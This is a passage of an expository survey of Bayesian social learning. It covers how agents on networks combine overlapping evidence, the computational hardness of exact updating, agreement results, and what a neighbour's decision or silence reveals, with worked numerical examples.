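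Suppose each generation has 100 members, and each member sees the beliefs of everyone in the previous generation. Each generation receives 100 new signals, but in the long run an agent's accuracy grows by the equivalent of only 1.99 signals per generation, because its predecessors all relied on the same earlier generation, which acts as the hub. The growth stays below two signals for generations of any size. This also holds if each agent sees only some of its predecessors, as long as all agents see the same number and every pair of agents has the same number in common. If agents see several past generations, the limit rises only to four.

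A small amount of extra information removes almost all of this loss. If each agent also learns the private signal of one member of the previous generation, such as a mentor, it can subtract that signal from the mentor's belief to get the evidence that the whole previous generation shared. It can then subtract this shared evidence from everyone else's beliefs to recover their signals. The newcomer to the three-agent line could do the same if agent 1 revealed its own evidence of 1.0. Subtracting 1.0 from agent 1's report of −0.5 gives agent 2's −1.5, and subtracting −1.5 from agent 3's report of −0.7 gives the missing 0.8.

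Keeping groups apart can also help someone who hears from all of them. Suppose an organisation divides 100 workers per generation into 50 pairs, and each new pair learns only from the pair it replaces. An executive who sees all the workers gains 75 signals per generation, compared with 1.99 if the workers all learn from one another. The workers themselves learn less in pairs, each gaining only 1.5 signals per generation.

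Dasaratha and He calculated what rational agents would learn on the Facebook friendship networks of 100 colleges. The agents lost between 25% and 74% of the available signals. Much of the variation depended on clustering, the tendency of a person's friends to be friends with each other.

### Repeated exchange on a known network

Information flows only one way in a layered network, so the final agent can't ask about an overlap. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators*, Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2010) let it flow both ways. Each agent receives one normally distributed signal, and all the signals are equally precise. In every round, the agents tell their neighbours their current estimates, then each forms the best estimate from everything it has heard so far. The agents know the network and remember every past report.

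On any connected network, all agents end up with the plain average of the signals, which is the pooled estimate, as DeMarzo and colleagues had already shown. Whenever two neighbours hold different estimates, at least one of them can learn from the other, so the process stops only when all agents agree. An agent never gives its own signal a weight below 1/N, where N is the number of agents, because the other N − 1 signals together can't be more than N − 1 times as precise as its own. Since all agents share the same estimate at consensus, every signal has a weight of at least 1/N in that estimate. The N weights add up to one, so each must be exactly 1/N.

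On the three-agent line, this takes two rounds. In the second round, agents 1 and 3 adopt agent 2's estimate. Unlike a DeGroot agent, agent 2 recognises that their reports contain nothing new, so it keeps its estimate.

If the network is a tree (a network with no loops), correcting for overlap is simple. In the first round, an agent adds its neighbours' log-odds to its own. In every later round, an agent with k neighbours adds up their latest reports and subtracts k − 1 copies of the log-odds it held two rounds earlier, because each neighbour's report includes that evidence once. In the second round on the line, agent 2 calculates −0.5 − 0.7 + 1.5 = 0.3. Agents 1 and 3 each have one neighbour, so they subtract nothing and copy agent 2's 0.3. Everyone then stays at 0.3.

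The tree rule fails when the network has loops. If four agents sit in a circle, each agent receives the opposite agent's signal from both sides, and the rule counts it twice. An agent that knows it is in a circle can avoid this by using the covariance weights, which account for every route.

### Speed and feasibility

Mossel and colleagues prove that the agents finish within 2ND rounds, where D is the network's diameter, the largest number of steps between any two agents. Each time an agent's estimate changes, it has learned a new combination of the signals, and there are only N independent combinations to learn. If an agent's estimate stays the same for 2D rounds, everyone must already agree.

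Every process takes at least D rounds, because the most distant signals take that long to arrive. Trees reach this minimum, as do some very symmetric networks such as hypercubes. Swapping the ends of two or three pairs of links was usually enough to slow the symmetric networks down. In simulations on random networks where everyone has d neighbours, the agents always finished in about N/d rounds. Mossel and colleagues conjecture that the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to N.

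The calculation stays feasible because every estimate is a weighted sum of the N signals, and the weights depend only on the network. An agent can therefore keep track of each report by storing N weights. From these weights it can calculate the covariance of any two reports, discard reports that add nothing new, and invert a matrix with at most N rows to find its own next weights. It has to do the same for every other agent to work out how their reports will depend on the signals. The work grows as a modest power of N, and the agents could do all of it before anyone receives a signal. However, Mossel and colleagues assume exact arithmetic, and rounding errors can become large when reports are nearly redundant. Exact updating can be far harder when signals aren't normal or agents see only each other's choices.

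The agents reach the pooled estimate without learning everyone's signals. In a star with a hub and three leaves, each leaf learns the hub's signal and the average of all four signals. Using its own signal as well, it can work out the average of the other two leaves' signals, but not either signal separately. On large trees, agents learn very little about most of the individuals far from them.

DeMarzo and colleagues thought it unrealistic to assume that everyone knows the whole network. Mossel and colleagues reply that an agent only needs the covariances between its neighbours' estimates, which it might learn without knowing the whole network. For example, an agent that had seen how its neighbours' past errors varied together could estimate R and apply the same weights.

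## The cost of exact Bayesian updating, and workable substitutes

When signals are normal and agents report estimates, an exact Bayesian on a known network only has to keep track of weights. Votes are harder to interpret, because an agent has to work out which combinations of everyone's private signals would have led its neighbour to vote as it did. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups Is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) gives a general procedure for doing this and shows that there is probably no procedure that does it quickly on every network.

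### Eliminating impossible signals

Suppose a fourth agent joins the end of the three-agent line, so that agents 3 and 4 can see each other. Each agent's signal now points to either H+ or H−, and everyone knows how reliable each signal is. The confidences of agents 1 to 4 are 1.0, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4, and the prior is even. Agent 2's signal points to H− and the others point to H+, so the pooled posterior log-odds are 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.7. In each round, the agents tell their neighbours only which hypothesis they favour.

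There are 16 possible combinations of four signals. In every round, each agent does the following:

1. It lists the combinations that fit everything it has seen so far.
2. For each combination, it works out what each neighbour would have known and how that neighbour would have voted.
3. It deletes every combination that predicts a different vote from the one it saw.
4. It adds up the probabilities of the remaining combinations under each hypothesis, and votes for the hypothesis with the larger total.

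The agents' log-odds develop as follows, and the sign of each number is the agent's vote:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Agent 1's own signal leaves eight possible combinations of signals, and agent 2's first vote reveals agent 2's signal, which leaves four. Agent 2 then switches to H+. By then it knows the first three agents' signals, so its log-odds are either 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 or 1.0 − 1.5 − 0.8 = −1.3. Agent 2 would switch to H+ only if its log-odds were positive, so agent 3's signal must point to H+.

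Two combinations remain, which differ only in agent 4's signal. Agent 2's vote in round 2 doesn't distinguish them, because agent 2 knew nothing about agent 4 yet. By round 3 agent 2 knew about agent 4, and it would have switched back to H− if agent 4's signal had pointed that way, since 0.3 − 0.4 is negative. Because its neighbour agent 2 did not switch, agent 1 learns the signal of agent 4, which is three steps away.

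All four agents reach the pooled posterior using votes alone, but the reasoning takes a lot of work. To interpret agent 2's vote, agent 1 has to work out how agent 2 interpreted agent 3's. In general, for every combination of signals, an agent must work out which combinations each of the others would still consider possible. With two-valued signals, each additional agent doubles the number of combinations and roughly quadruples the work. For thirty agents, there are about a billion combinations, and the procedure may have to compare about 6 × 10¹⁷ pairs of them.

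### Why there is probably no general shortcut

The correct weight for a neighbour's vote depends on what else the agent knows, so fixed weights do not generally reproduce exact Bayesian updating. Suppose two agents each receive a signal that is positive with probability 0.4 under H+ and 0.3 under H−. A third agent, a relay with no evidence of its own, sees both agents' votes. It votes for H+ if at least one signal is positive, because even one positive and one negative signal slightly favour H+ (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 against 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21). For an observer who sees only the relay, its vote for H+ has a weight of ln(0.64/0.51) = 0.23. The weight is zero if the observer knows that one of the signals was positive, and ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 if it knows instead that this signal was negative.

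Hązła and colleagues build a hard problem from many such relays by taking any graph and putting an agent with a signal at each node and a relay on each link. If every relay votes for H+, the nodes with positive signals must form a vertex cover, meaning a set of nodes that touches every link. To know how many signals were positive, the observer needs to know the size of the smallest vertex cover. Finding that size is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nearly all computer scientists believe no fast method exists. It is NP-hard even to distinguish graphs that have a cover with at most 85% of the nodes from graphs whose covers all need at least 99.9%.

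Nearly all signals must have been positive in the second kind of graph, which strongly favours H+, while the evidence for H+ is probably weaker in the first kind. Hązła and colleagues add one more agent with strong evidence for H−, chosen so that the observer should be nearly certain of H+ in the second kind of graph and of H− in the first. An approximate answer is therefore as hard to find as an exact one.

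Revealing full beliefs doesn't remove the difficulty, because a belief combines several signals into one sum. In the proof for this case, each relay sees three ordinary agents and one special agent that all the relays share. A positive signal from the special agent changes the log-odds by twice as much as one from an ordinary agent. The observer learns from each relay's belief that the total is three units, so either all three ordinary signals were positive, or the special signal and exactly one ordinary signal were. Because the relays share the special agent, the second explanation must hold for every relay at once, and deciding whether it can is another NP-hard problem. With 99 ordinary agents, the observer's log-odds should be about −5 if the second explanation is possible and about 40 if it isn't.

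These problems arise after only two rounds. A follow-up paper, *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018), shows that longer exchanges of votes can be harder still. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. A typical one is to decide whether there is a choice of some variables such that, for every choice of others, a further choice makes a formula true. In the proof, each additional layer of "there is" or "for every" takes two more rounds of voting. Approximating the belief is again as hard as calculating it exactly.

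The PSPACE proof doesn't carry over to agents who report beliefs with unlimited precision. The exact value of such a belief can depend on how many solutions a formula has, but later steps of the construction need reports that don't vary with that number. For these agents, the paper instead proves that the calculation is at least as hard as counting the solutions.

### What the hardness results mean for ordinary networks

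These worst-case results make it very unlikely that one fast method works for all networks and all signals, but they don't show that a typical committee or group of friends faces a hard problem. In the vertex-cover proof, the observer's problem is hard only when every relay votes for H+. On the graphs without a small cover, this requires at least 99.9% of the signals to be positive, although each has at most a 40% chance of being positive. The proof also guarantees only about 0.00022 units of log-odds per node, so it needs about 13,000 nodes to ensure that the observer should be 95% sure. Other hard networks may be smaller, and whether hard cases can be common is an open question.

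The 2018 paper addresses the possible objection that the special agents in these proofs have implausibly strong evidence. It gives a version that uses at most fifty kinds of signal, all of fixed strength, but requires a larger network.

Exact Bayesian updating is easy to compute in several kinds of network. In a transitive network, an agent directly sees everyone who influences its neighbours, as in a meeting where everyone hears everyone. It can then check each neighbour's possible signals separately, because it has seen everything that neighbour saw. With thirty agents and two-valued signals, it needs a list of at most 60 entries instead of a billion. The calculation also stays manageable in a large organisation if only a few people influence any one member, directly or indirectly.

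Real networks are rarely transitive, and Bikhchandani and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume perfect rationality in them because the inferences are so complex. A natural substitute is to repeat the first round's Bayesian update, but Rahimian and Jadbabaie showed that this makes agents overconfident.

### What exact agents would achieve

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's belief, knows that the other knows this, and so on, those beliefs must be equal.

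To see why, suppose Alice and Bob have exchanged beliefs until neither belief will change again, with Alice at 0.7 and Bob at 0.4. An outsider with the same prior who has heard the whole conversation should adopt Alice's 0.7, because she knows everything the outsider knows and more. For the same reason, the outsider should adopt Bob's 0.4. The outsider can't do both, so the conversation cannot end with Alice and Bob disagreeing.

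*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) uses a similar outsider to show that agreement comes quickly. A question with two possible answers involves at most one bit of uncertainty. As long as some agent's private information would give the outsider more than ε bits, another round of announcements reveals more than ε/2 bits on average. So this can happen at most 2/ε times, or 200 times if ε is 0.01, however much the agents know. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents can reach approximate agreement even if they say only whether their belief is well above, well below or close to the outsider's.

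On a network, agents who update exactly and exchange votes eventually all vote the same way or become indifferent, if a chain of links leads from every agent to every other. Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv gave the original argument in 2003, and other researchers later corrected an error in it. According to Hązła and colleagues, agreement takes at most n × 2ⁿ rounds for n agents, and nobody knows whether this limit can be lowered. For four agents the limit is 64 rounds, but the four agents on the line agreed after three. The 2018 paper suggests that the difficulty of the calculations could help explain why honest people keep disagreeing.

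### Agreement on the wrong answer

Exact agents can agree and still be wrong, even when their pooled evidence clearly favours the other answer. Suppose two hubs see each other, and each has two leaves that see only their own hub. Both hubs have signals for H− with confidence 1.0, and all four leaves have signals for H+ with confidence 0.9. The pooled log-odds for H+ are 4 × 0.9 − 2 × 1.0 = 1.6, which is a probability of 0.83.

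After the first votes, each leaf has log-odds of 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 and switches to H−. Each hub has 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2 and stays with H−. All six agents now agree, and they never change their votes again. A hub learns nothing more from the other hub's vote, because the two hubs' signals together outweigh those of any two leaves. A leaf has no reason to vote against its hub, because the hub knows everything the leaf knows.

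If the agents reported beliefs instead, each hub would hear −0.2 from the other. It would subtract the two hubs' combined −2.0 to find that the other hub's leaves had contributed 1.8, then add that to its own −0.2 to reach the correct 1.6.

Agents can also agree on a belief that differs from the pooled posterior, as do the two agents who each see one coin and must say whether the coins differ. Mossel and Tamuz show that this cannot happen when signals are independent given the state, and Kong and Schoenebeck prove a version for approximate agreement when all announcements are public. Under these conditions, the signals together provide no more information than the sum of what each provides alone. If each of n agents has private information that would give the outsider at most ε bits, the group is missing at most nε bits. Ten agents with at most 0.01 bits each are missing at most 0.1 bits.

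How close two beliefs are also depends on the measure of distance. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of two experts who assign a catastrophe probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻². These beliefs differ by about 0.01 in probability but by about 18 in log-odds. The paper's proof that agreement implies accuracy when the experts' signals are substitutes covers many measures of distance, including ones under which these two beliefs are far apart.

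### Choosing when the overlap is unknown

An agent that doesn't know how its neighbours' evidence overlaps can look for a rule that works acceptably whatever the overlap. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) prove that for two hypotheses and two possible actions, the rule with the best guaranteed result is to use only the best source.

In their example, half of the patients have Covid and half have flu. A treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. Coughs occur in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and fever occurs in 50% of Covid cases and 10% of flu cases, but nobody has studied how often the two symptoms occur together. Treating everyone with a cough gives an average value of (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20)/2 = 8.5 per patient, however often the symptoms occur together. Treating everyone with a fever gives 6.5.

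A Bayesian who assumed that the symptoms were independent given the disease would treat anyone with either symptom. If the assumption is right, the value of this policy is 8.75, compared with 8.5 for using coughs alone. But if all Covid patients with a fever also have a cough, and no flu patient has both, the value falls to 7.5. Assuming independence therefore risks losing 1.0 to gain 0.25.

Following only one source can lose a lot of accuracy when many are available. If 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time, while someone who followed only one of them would be right 60% of the time. De Oliveira and colleagues also find that agents with more than two actions may need more than one source. For example, when there are two separate treatments, the best guarantee can come from using coughs to decide on one and fever to decide on the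 other.

### Reporting an uncertainty with each estimate

In *Leveraging Uncertainty in Collective Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneity*, Mengers, Raoufi and colleagues (2024) study agents who estimate a number and report the estimate and its variance. They compare two ways of combining these reports. The independence rule adds the precisions, as a naive Bayesian agent would. The cautious rule comes from covariance intersection, a method engineers use when they don't know how measurements are correlated.

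Covariance intersection gives each report a share ω, and the shares add up to one:

combined precision = ω₁τ₁ + … + ωₙτₙ

combined estimate = (ω₁τ₁y₁ + … + ωₙτₙyₙ)/(ω₁τ₁ + … + ωₙτₙ)

The combined precision is an average of the individual precisions, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If each agent states its own variance correctly, the combined variance is never too small, whatever the correlations. Choosing the shares that guarantee the smallest variance again means using only the most precise report.

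Mengers and colleagues make the shares proportional to precision but keep ordinary precision weights for the estimate. In the feeding-ground example, with estimates of 10 km and 14 km and variances of 1 and 4, both of their rules give 10.8 km. The independence rule gives a variance of 0.8 and the cautious rule 1.18. If the two errors were perfectly correlated, the true variance would be 1.44, so even the cautious rule can give a variance that is somewhat too small. Standard covariance intersection with the same shares gives 10.2 km and also a variance of 1.18, which is large enough for that estimate even if the errors are perfectly correlated.

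The two rules diverge much further over many rounds. Suppose 100 agents sit in a circle, each sees two neighbours, and each starts with a variance of 1. Under the independence rule, an agent's stated precision triples every round, so after ten rounds it states a variance of 1/59,049, although all the evidence in the group supports a variance no lower than 1/100. Under the cautious rule, the stated variance stays at 1.

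When everyone is equally well informed, the cautious rule gives equal weight to every report in every round, so its estimates exactly match those of DeGroot's rule with equal weights. It keeps agents from becoming overconfident but, like DeGroot's rule, gives the hub of a large star far too much influence.

### How the rules perform

Mengers and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents for ten rounds and ran each setting 100 times. They drew the standard deviation of each agent's initial error from a range centred on 5. At one extreme all agents had the same value, and at the other the values ranged from 2.5 to 7.5. The networks ranged from a star to random networks with about the same average number of links per agent, but with the links spread more evenly.

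They compared the two rules with two versions of DeGroot averaging. In one, agents weighted themselves and each neighbour equally. In the other, all agents used the same weight for their own opinion, which the researchers chose afterwards to minimise error in that setting.

When agents had similar information and numbers of neighbours, the rules that used uncertainty performed about as well as these versions of averaging. As the agents became more varied, those rules did better. Averaging hardly benefited from differences in information quality, because its weights don't depend on quality. With the widest range of standard deviations, a plain average of all 100 initial estimates would have a variance of about 0.27, while ideal precision weights would reduce it to about 0.19.

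The independence rule led the agents to agree faster and had the lowest overall error in varied groups. But in uniform groups, its consensus was further from the truth than the cautious rule's. Neither rule requires much more work than averaging, since an agent only needs its neighbours' current estimates and variances.

### Overconfident agents at the centre

Both rules rely on agents to report their uncertainty correctly. To test what happens when they don't, Mengers and colleagues gave every agent the same true standard deviation of 5 but varied the standard deviations the agents reported. When the misreporting was unrelated to position, underconfidence did little harm, and the error rose substantially only when agents were overconfident on average and their reports varied widely.

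Overconfidence was most damaging when concentrated in central agents. In the most extreme setting, an agent with n neighbours claimed a standard deviation proportional to 1 − n/100. The hub of a star with 99 leaves would then claim a standard deviation 99 times smaller than a leaf's, and therefore a precision 9,801 times higher. Each leaf would give the hub's first report 99.99% of the weight, and the hub would give its own opinion 99%. The group would quickly adopt the hub's opinion, with a variance of about 25, compared with 0.25 for an equal average of all 100 opinions. DeGroot averaging with equal weights would give the hub only about a third of the influence, and the variance would be about 3.

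The cautious rule was more vulnerable to such errors than the independence rule, probably because under the cautious rule many modest reports can never add up to more precision than one exaggerated report. Under the independence rule, leaves that talk to one another can gain enough precision to resist an overconfident hub, at least if the hub exaggerates only moderately.

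## What a neighbour's decision, or silence, reveals

An agent that reports a variance with each estimate tells its neighbours how much weight to give that estimate. But many agents reveal only their decisions, which they make when they are ready. For example, a trader buys a stock once the case for it looks strong enough, and a foraging animal sets off for one of two feeding grounds. Neighbours see what such an agent chose and when, but until then they see only that it hasn't chosen. Karamched and colleagues work out what a Bayesian should infer from a neighbour's decision and from the absence of one.

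### Gathering evidence up to a threshold

Each agent makes a series of private observations, which are independent given the state. Its log-odds start at zero, and each observation adds its log-likelihood ratio to them. They therefore follow a random walk that tends to drift towards the truth. The agent chooses H+ when its log-odds reach an upper threshold and H− when they reach a lower one. It then stops observing and can't change its mind.

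Wald (1945) introduced this procedure in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* to test hypotheses with as little data as possible. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

In Karamched and colleagues' main example, each observation moves the log-odds up by 1, down by 1, or not at all. These steps have probabilities p, q and s if H+ is true, with p and q swapped if H− is true. A step up multiplies the odds by p/q, so p/q must equal e for the log-odds to rise by exactly 1. The numbers below use p = e/7 ≈ 0.39 and q = 1/7 ≈ 0.14, which leaves s ≈ 0.47.

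The threshold determines the agent's accuracy. Suppose the thresholds are +2 and −2. Every path that ends at +2 has two more steps up than down, so it is e² (about 7.4) times as likely if H+ is true as if H− is true. The agent is therefore 7.4 times as likely to choose H+ correctly as to choose it wrongly. By symmetry, this is also the ratio of its accuracy to its error rate, so it is right 88% of the time. For thresholds of +θ and −θ,

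θ = ln(accuracy/error rate)

which is the same as the weight of a vote. Bate, Pilgrim and Mann (2026), in *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes*, use θ = 1 in most of their simulations. It gives an accuracy of 73%, close to that of people deciding alone in a "stay-or-escape" experiment. A threshold of 0.2 gives 55%, roughly the accuracy of mosquitofish in an experiment with a hidden predator.

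If the observations are frequent and individually weak, the walk becomes a smooth process called the drift-diffusion model:

dy = ±α dt + √(2α) dW

Here y is the agent's log-odds, and dW is random noise with mean zero and variance dt. The first term moves y upwards if H+ is true and downwards if H− is. Without thresholds, y after a time t would have a normal distribution with mean ±αt and variance 2αt. Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić (2015), in *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments*, derive this process from the random walk and show that the drift α is the average log-likelihood ratio gained per unit of time. For example, if measurements are normal with variance σ² and a mean of +μ or −μ, each one adds 2μ²/σ² on average, with a variance twice as large. The quality of an agent's evidence is therefore described by α alone. All this assumes that the state stays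 the same. Veliz-Cuba and colleagues show that an ideal agent must also discount old evidence if the state can change.

Higher thresholds make agents more accurate but slower. In this notation, *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (Srivastava and Leonard, 2014) gives the average decision time as (θ/α) × tanh(θ/2). With α = 1, an agent with a threshold of 1 takes 0.46 units of time on average. An agent with a threshold of 3 is right 95% of the time, but takes 2.72 units, almost six times as long.

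### What a decision is worth

Suppose agent 2 watches agent 1, who sees nobody. Both have thresholds of +2 and −2, and agent 1 chooses H+ after its fourth observation. Its log-odds may have gone up, down, up and up, or they may have gone up twice and stayed the same after the other two observations. Agent 2 can't tell which path occurred, but each is e² times as likely under H+ as under H−, so their total probability is also e² times as high under H+. Agent 2 should therefore add exactly 2 to its own log-odds. If agent 1 had chosen H−, agent 2 should have subtracted 2.

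The same would be true whether agent 1 decided after two observations or two hundred. Agent 2 knows how informative agent 1's observations are, so the time agent 1 took doesn't indicate its confidence here.

If the steps don't land on the threshold, the decision is worth slightly more than the threshold. An agent with a threshold of 1.5 and steps of 1 stops at 2, so its decision is worth 2. Karamched and colleagues prove that the excess is never larger than the largest log-likelihood ratio the final observation could have had, so it is negligible when individual observations are weak.

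Here, an agent's choice reveals both the sign and the size of its log-odds, because the agent acts as soon as it reaches its threshold. Earlier, a choice revealed only the sign. If agent 1 had been forced to vote after two observations, tossing a coin if its log-odds were zero, its vote would have been worth only 0.76.

Agent 2 has to know agent 1's threshold, which may differ from its own. In *Diversity Improves Speed and Accuracy in Social Networks*, Karamched, Stickler and colleagues (2020) consider agents with "consensus bias", who assume that everyone else shares their threshold. Suppose a hasty neighbour with a threshold of 0.5 chooses H+. A cautious observer with a threshold of 2 and log-odds of −0.8 should add 0.5, which moves it to −0.3, so it still favours H−. With consensus bias, it adds 2 instead and moves to 1.2, which favours H+. An observer could learn which neighbours are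 hasty by watching them make many decisions, but in the model each neighbour makes only one.

Agent 2's log-odds jump once, when it sees the decision, and then change only with its own observations. Bate and colleagues contrast this with a more common type of model, in which neighbours who have decided push an undecided agent's log-odds steadily in their direction. Those models are easier to compute, but the push depends only on how many neighbours have chosen each option, not on the order in which they decided. They may suit agents who can't remember who decided when. The modeller can also choose the size of the push freely, whereas Bayes' rule fixes the size of the jump.

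### What silence is worth

An agent that hasn't decided may still reveal something. Let S₊ be the probability that agent 1 is still undecided after a given number of observations if H+ is true, and S₋ the same probability if H− is true. By Bayes' rule, agent 1's silence changes agent 2's log-odds by

ln(S₊/S₋)

If agent 1's thresholds are +2 and −2, the evidence from its silence is zero. Every path that leaves agent 1 undecided has a mirror image, with up and down steps swapped, that also leaves it undecided. The mirror image is as likely under H− as the original is under H+, so S₊ and S₋ are equal. In general, silence carries no evidence when both the thresholds and the observations are symmetric.

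Agents often have reason to use unequal thresholds, for example because one kind of error is more serious. Suppose agent 1 chooses H+ at +2 but H− already at −1. After one observation it can only have chosen H−, which it does with probability 0.14 if H+ is true and 0.39 if H− is true. If it stays silent, that is evidence for H+:

| Observations without a decision | S₊ | S₋ | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
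| 1 | 0.857 | 0.612 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.639 | 0.409 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.459 | 0.283 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.198 | 0.49 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The change levels off because an undecided agent's log-odds can only be 0 or 1. Let r be the probability that they are 1 divided by the probability that they are 0, if H+ is true. An agent at 1 either stayed there or stepped up from 0, and an agent at 0 either stayed there or stepped down from 1. Once r has settled, it must therefore satisfy

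r = (p + s × r)/(s + q × r)

which simplifies to r² = p/q = e, so r is √e. Paths that end at 0 are equally likely under both hypotheses, while paths that end at 1 are e times as likely under H+. The ratio S₊/S₋ is therefore (1 + √e)/(1 + √e/e), which is √e, and its logarithm is 1/2.

Silence generally favours the option with the more distant threshold, because an agent heading for the nearer one would probably have decided already. The exact pattern depends on the observations. If every observation moves agent 1 up or down (s = 0), an undecided agent 1 must be at 0 after an even number of observations and at 1 after an odd number. The evidence from its silence therefore alternates between 0 and 1 while it remains undecided.

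When agent 1 decides, the evidence from its decision replaces the evidence from its silence. If it chooses H− after four silent observations, agent 2 removes the 0.49 it had added for the silence and subtracts 1, so agent 2's log-odds fall by 1.49.

A single neighbour's silence is weak evidence unless the thresholds are very unequal, but silence from many neighbours adds up. Suppose agent 2 watches ten such agents, who don't watch one another. If none of them has decided after one observation, agent 2 should add ten times 0.34, or 3.4, which raises an even prior to a probability of 0.97 for H+. Karamched and colleagues give the example of a desirable new product. If a large share of a social network hesitates to buy it, something may be wrong with it.

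Silence can also matter under symmetric thresholds if the agents share some of their evidence. Suppose two agents have thresholds of +2 and −2, and every observation is worth +1 or −1. They share their first observation but make different second ones. If agent 1 then chooses H+, both of its observations must have favoured H+. If agent 2 remains undecided, its second observation must have favoured H−, because the shared one favoured H+. An outsider who knows all this can count two observations for H+ and one against, so the outsider's log-odds are 1. This gives agent 1's choice a 73% chance of being right, although agent 1 is 88% sure. If all the observations had been independent, agent 2's silence would have meant only that its two observations cancelled out, and the outsider's log-odds would be 2.

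*Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (Stickler, Ott and colleagues, 2023) studies larger groups of this kind, in which agents don't see one another's choices or know which observations they share. The first agent to decide is less accurate than an agent on its own whenever all the agents share part of the evidence, and the loss of accuracy is greatest when they share about half of it.

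### Two agents who watch each other

If agents 1 and 2 can see each other, each can draw conclusions from the other's silence, and both know this. Karamched and colleagues assume that after each private observation, the agents keep updating until neither can learn anything more from the other, and only then make their next observation.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose each agent has made one observation, which was either strong or weak and favoured either H+ or H−. Out of twelve cases, each type of observation occurs this often:

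| Observation | Cases if H+ is true | Cases if H− is true | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for H+ | 5 | 1 | 1.61 |
| Weak, for H+ | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Weak, for H− | 2 | 4 | −0.69 |
| Strong, for H− | 1 | 5 | −1.61 |

The thresholds are +2 and −1, and both agents happen to have weak evidence.

An agent with strong evidence for H− would choose H− at once. When neither agent does, each can rule out the bottom row for the other. The remaining rows contain eleven cases under H+ and seven under H−, so each agent adds ln(11/7) = 0.45. This would take an agent with strong evidence for H+ to 2.06, past the threshold. When neither agent chooses H+, each can rule out the top row for the other as well. The two remaining rows contain six cases under each hypothesis, so the other agent's silence now favours neither, and both agents subtract the 0.45 they added. An agent with weak evidence wouldn't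 decide yet, so further silence rules out nothing. The exchange ends, and both agents make another observation.

Each round of silence that adds information rules out at least one amount of private evidence the other agent might have. After any number of observations there are only finitely many such amounts, so the exchange must end. In one of Karamched and colleagues' examples, with thresholds of +20 and −8, the exchange took seven rounds after one of the observations. Until one of them decides, identical agents get the same social information from each other, and they could calculate it in advance because it doesn't depend on what either has privately observed. If the thresholds and observations are symmetric, silence adds no information, and each agent relies on its own observations until one of them decides.

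When one agent decides, the other must not count its own silence as evidence. Suppose agent 1 had strong evidence for H+ and chose H+ in the second round. Its log-odds were 2.06, but 0.45 of that came from agent 2's silence. Agent 2 should therefore add only 1.61, the evidence that agent 1 gathered itself. In general, the observer should add roughly the threshold minus what the decider had already learned from the observer.

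Two agents who watch each other can still disagree. Suppose the thresholds are +2 and −2, and agent 1 chooses H+ when agent 2's private log-odds are −1.2. This choice raises agent 2's log-odds to 0.8, a probability of 0.69 for H+. Agent 2 then gathers evidence until that probability reaches either 0.88 or 0.12. A Bayesian's expected future belief equals its current belief, so these two outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, must average 0.69. Agent 2 therefore has a 25% chance of choosing H−.

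If agent 1's neighbour then chooses H−, its total log-odds are −2 even though they include +2 from agent 1, so its private evidence must be −4. Agent 1 can infer this, and its own log-odds become 2 − 4 = −2. It would now choose H− too, but its choice is irreversible. The agents therefore end up with the same beliefs but different choices. Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns beliefs, which agents can revise.

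### Averaging over agents nobody can see

An agent's neighbours may have neighbours it can't see. Suppose three agents form a one-way line, in which agent 2 watches agent 1 and agent 3 watches agent 2. The decision thresholds are +2 and −2. As long as agent 2 is undecided, agent 3 learns nothing from it, even though agent 1 may already have decided. Every history of agents 1 and 2 has an equally plausible mirror image, so the evidence cancels out.

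When agent 2 chooses H+, agent 3 has to consider two explanations. Agent 2's latest private observation may have taken it to the threshold, in which case its log-odds are 2. Alternatively, agent 1 may have just chosen H+, adding 2 to agent 2's log-odds. This makes agent 2 follow immediately if its private log-odds were 0 or 1, and takes it to 2 or 3. Agent 3 can't tell these explanations apart, so it adds up their probabilities under each hypothesis. If agent 2 chooses H+ after its second observation, they are as follows:

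| Explanation | Probability if H+ is true | Probability if H− is true | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2's own evidence reached +2 | 15.1% | 2.0% | 2.00 |
| Agent 1 chose H+ and agent 2 followed | 10.5% | 0.9% | 2.40 |
| Either | 25.6% | 3.0% | 2.15 |

The second explanation is worth more because it involves two agents' evidence. Agent 1 contributes 2, and agent 2 contributes 0.40 because it would not have followed if its own evidence had favoured H−. Agent 3 should therefore add 2.15, slightly more than agent 2's threshold.

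In general, let f be the probability that agent 2 was following agent 1, given that H+ is true and agent 2 has just chosen H+. Let R be the log-likelihood ratio of the fact that agent 2's private evidence did not favour H−. Then agent 3 should add

θ − ln(1 − f + f × e^(−R))

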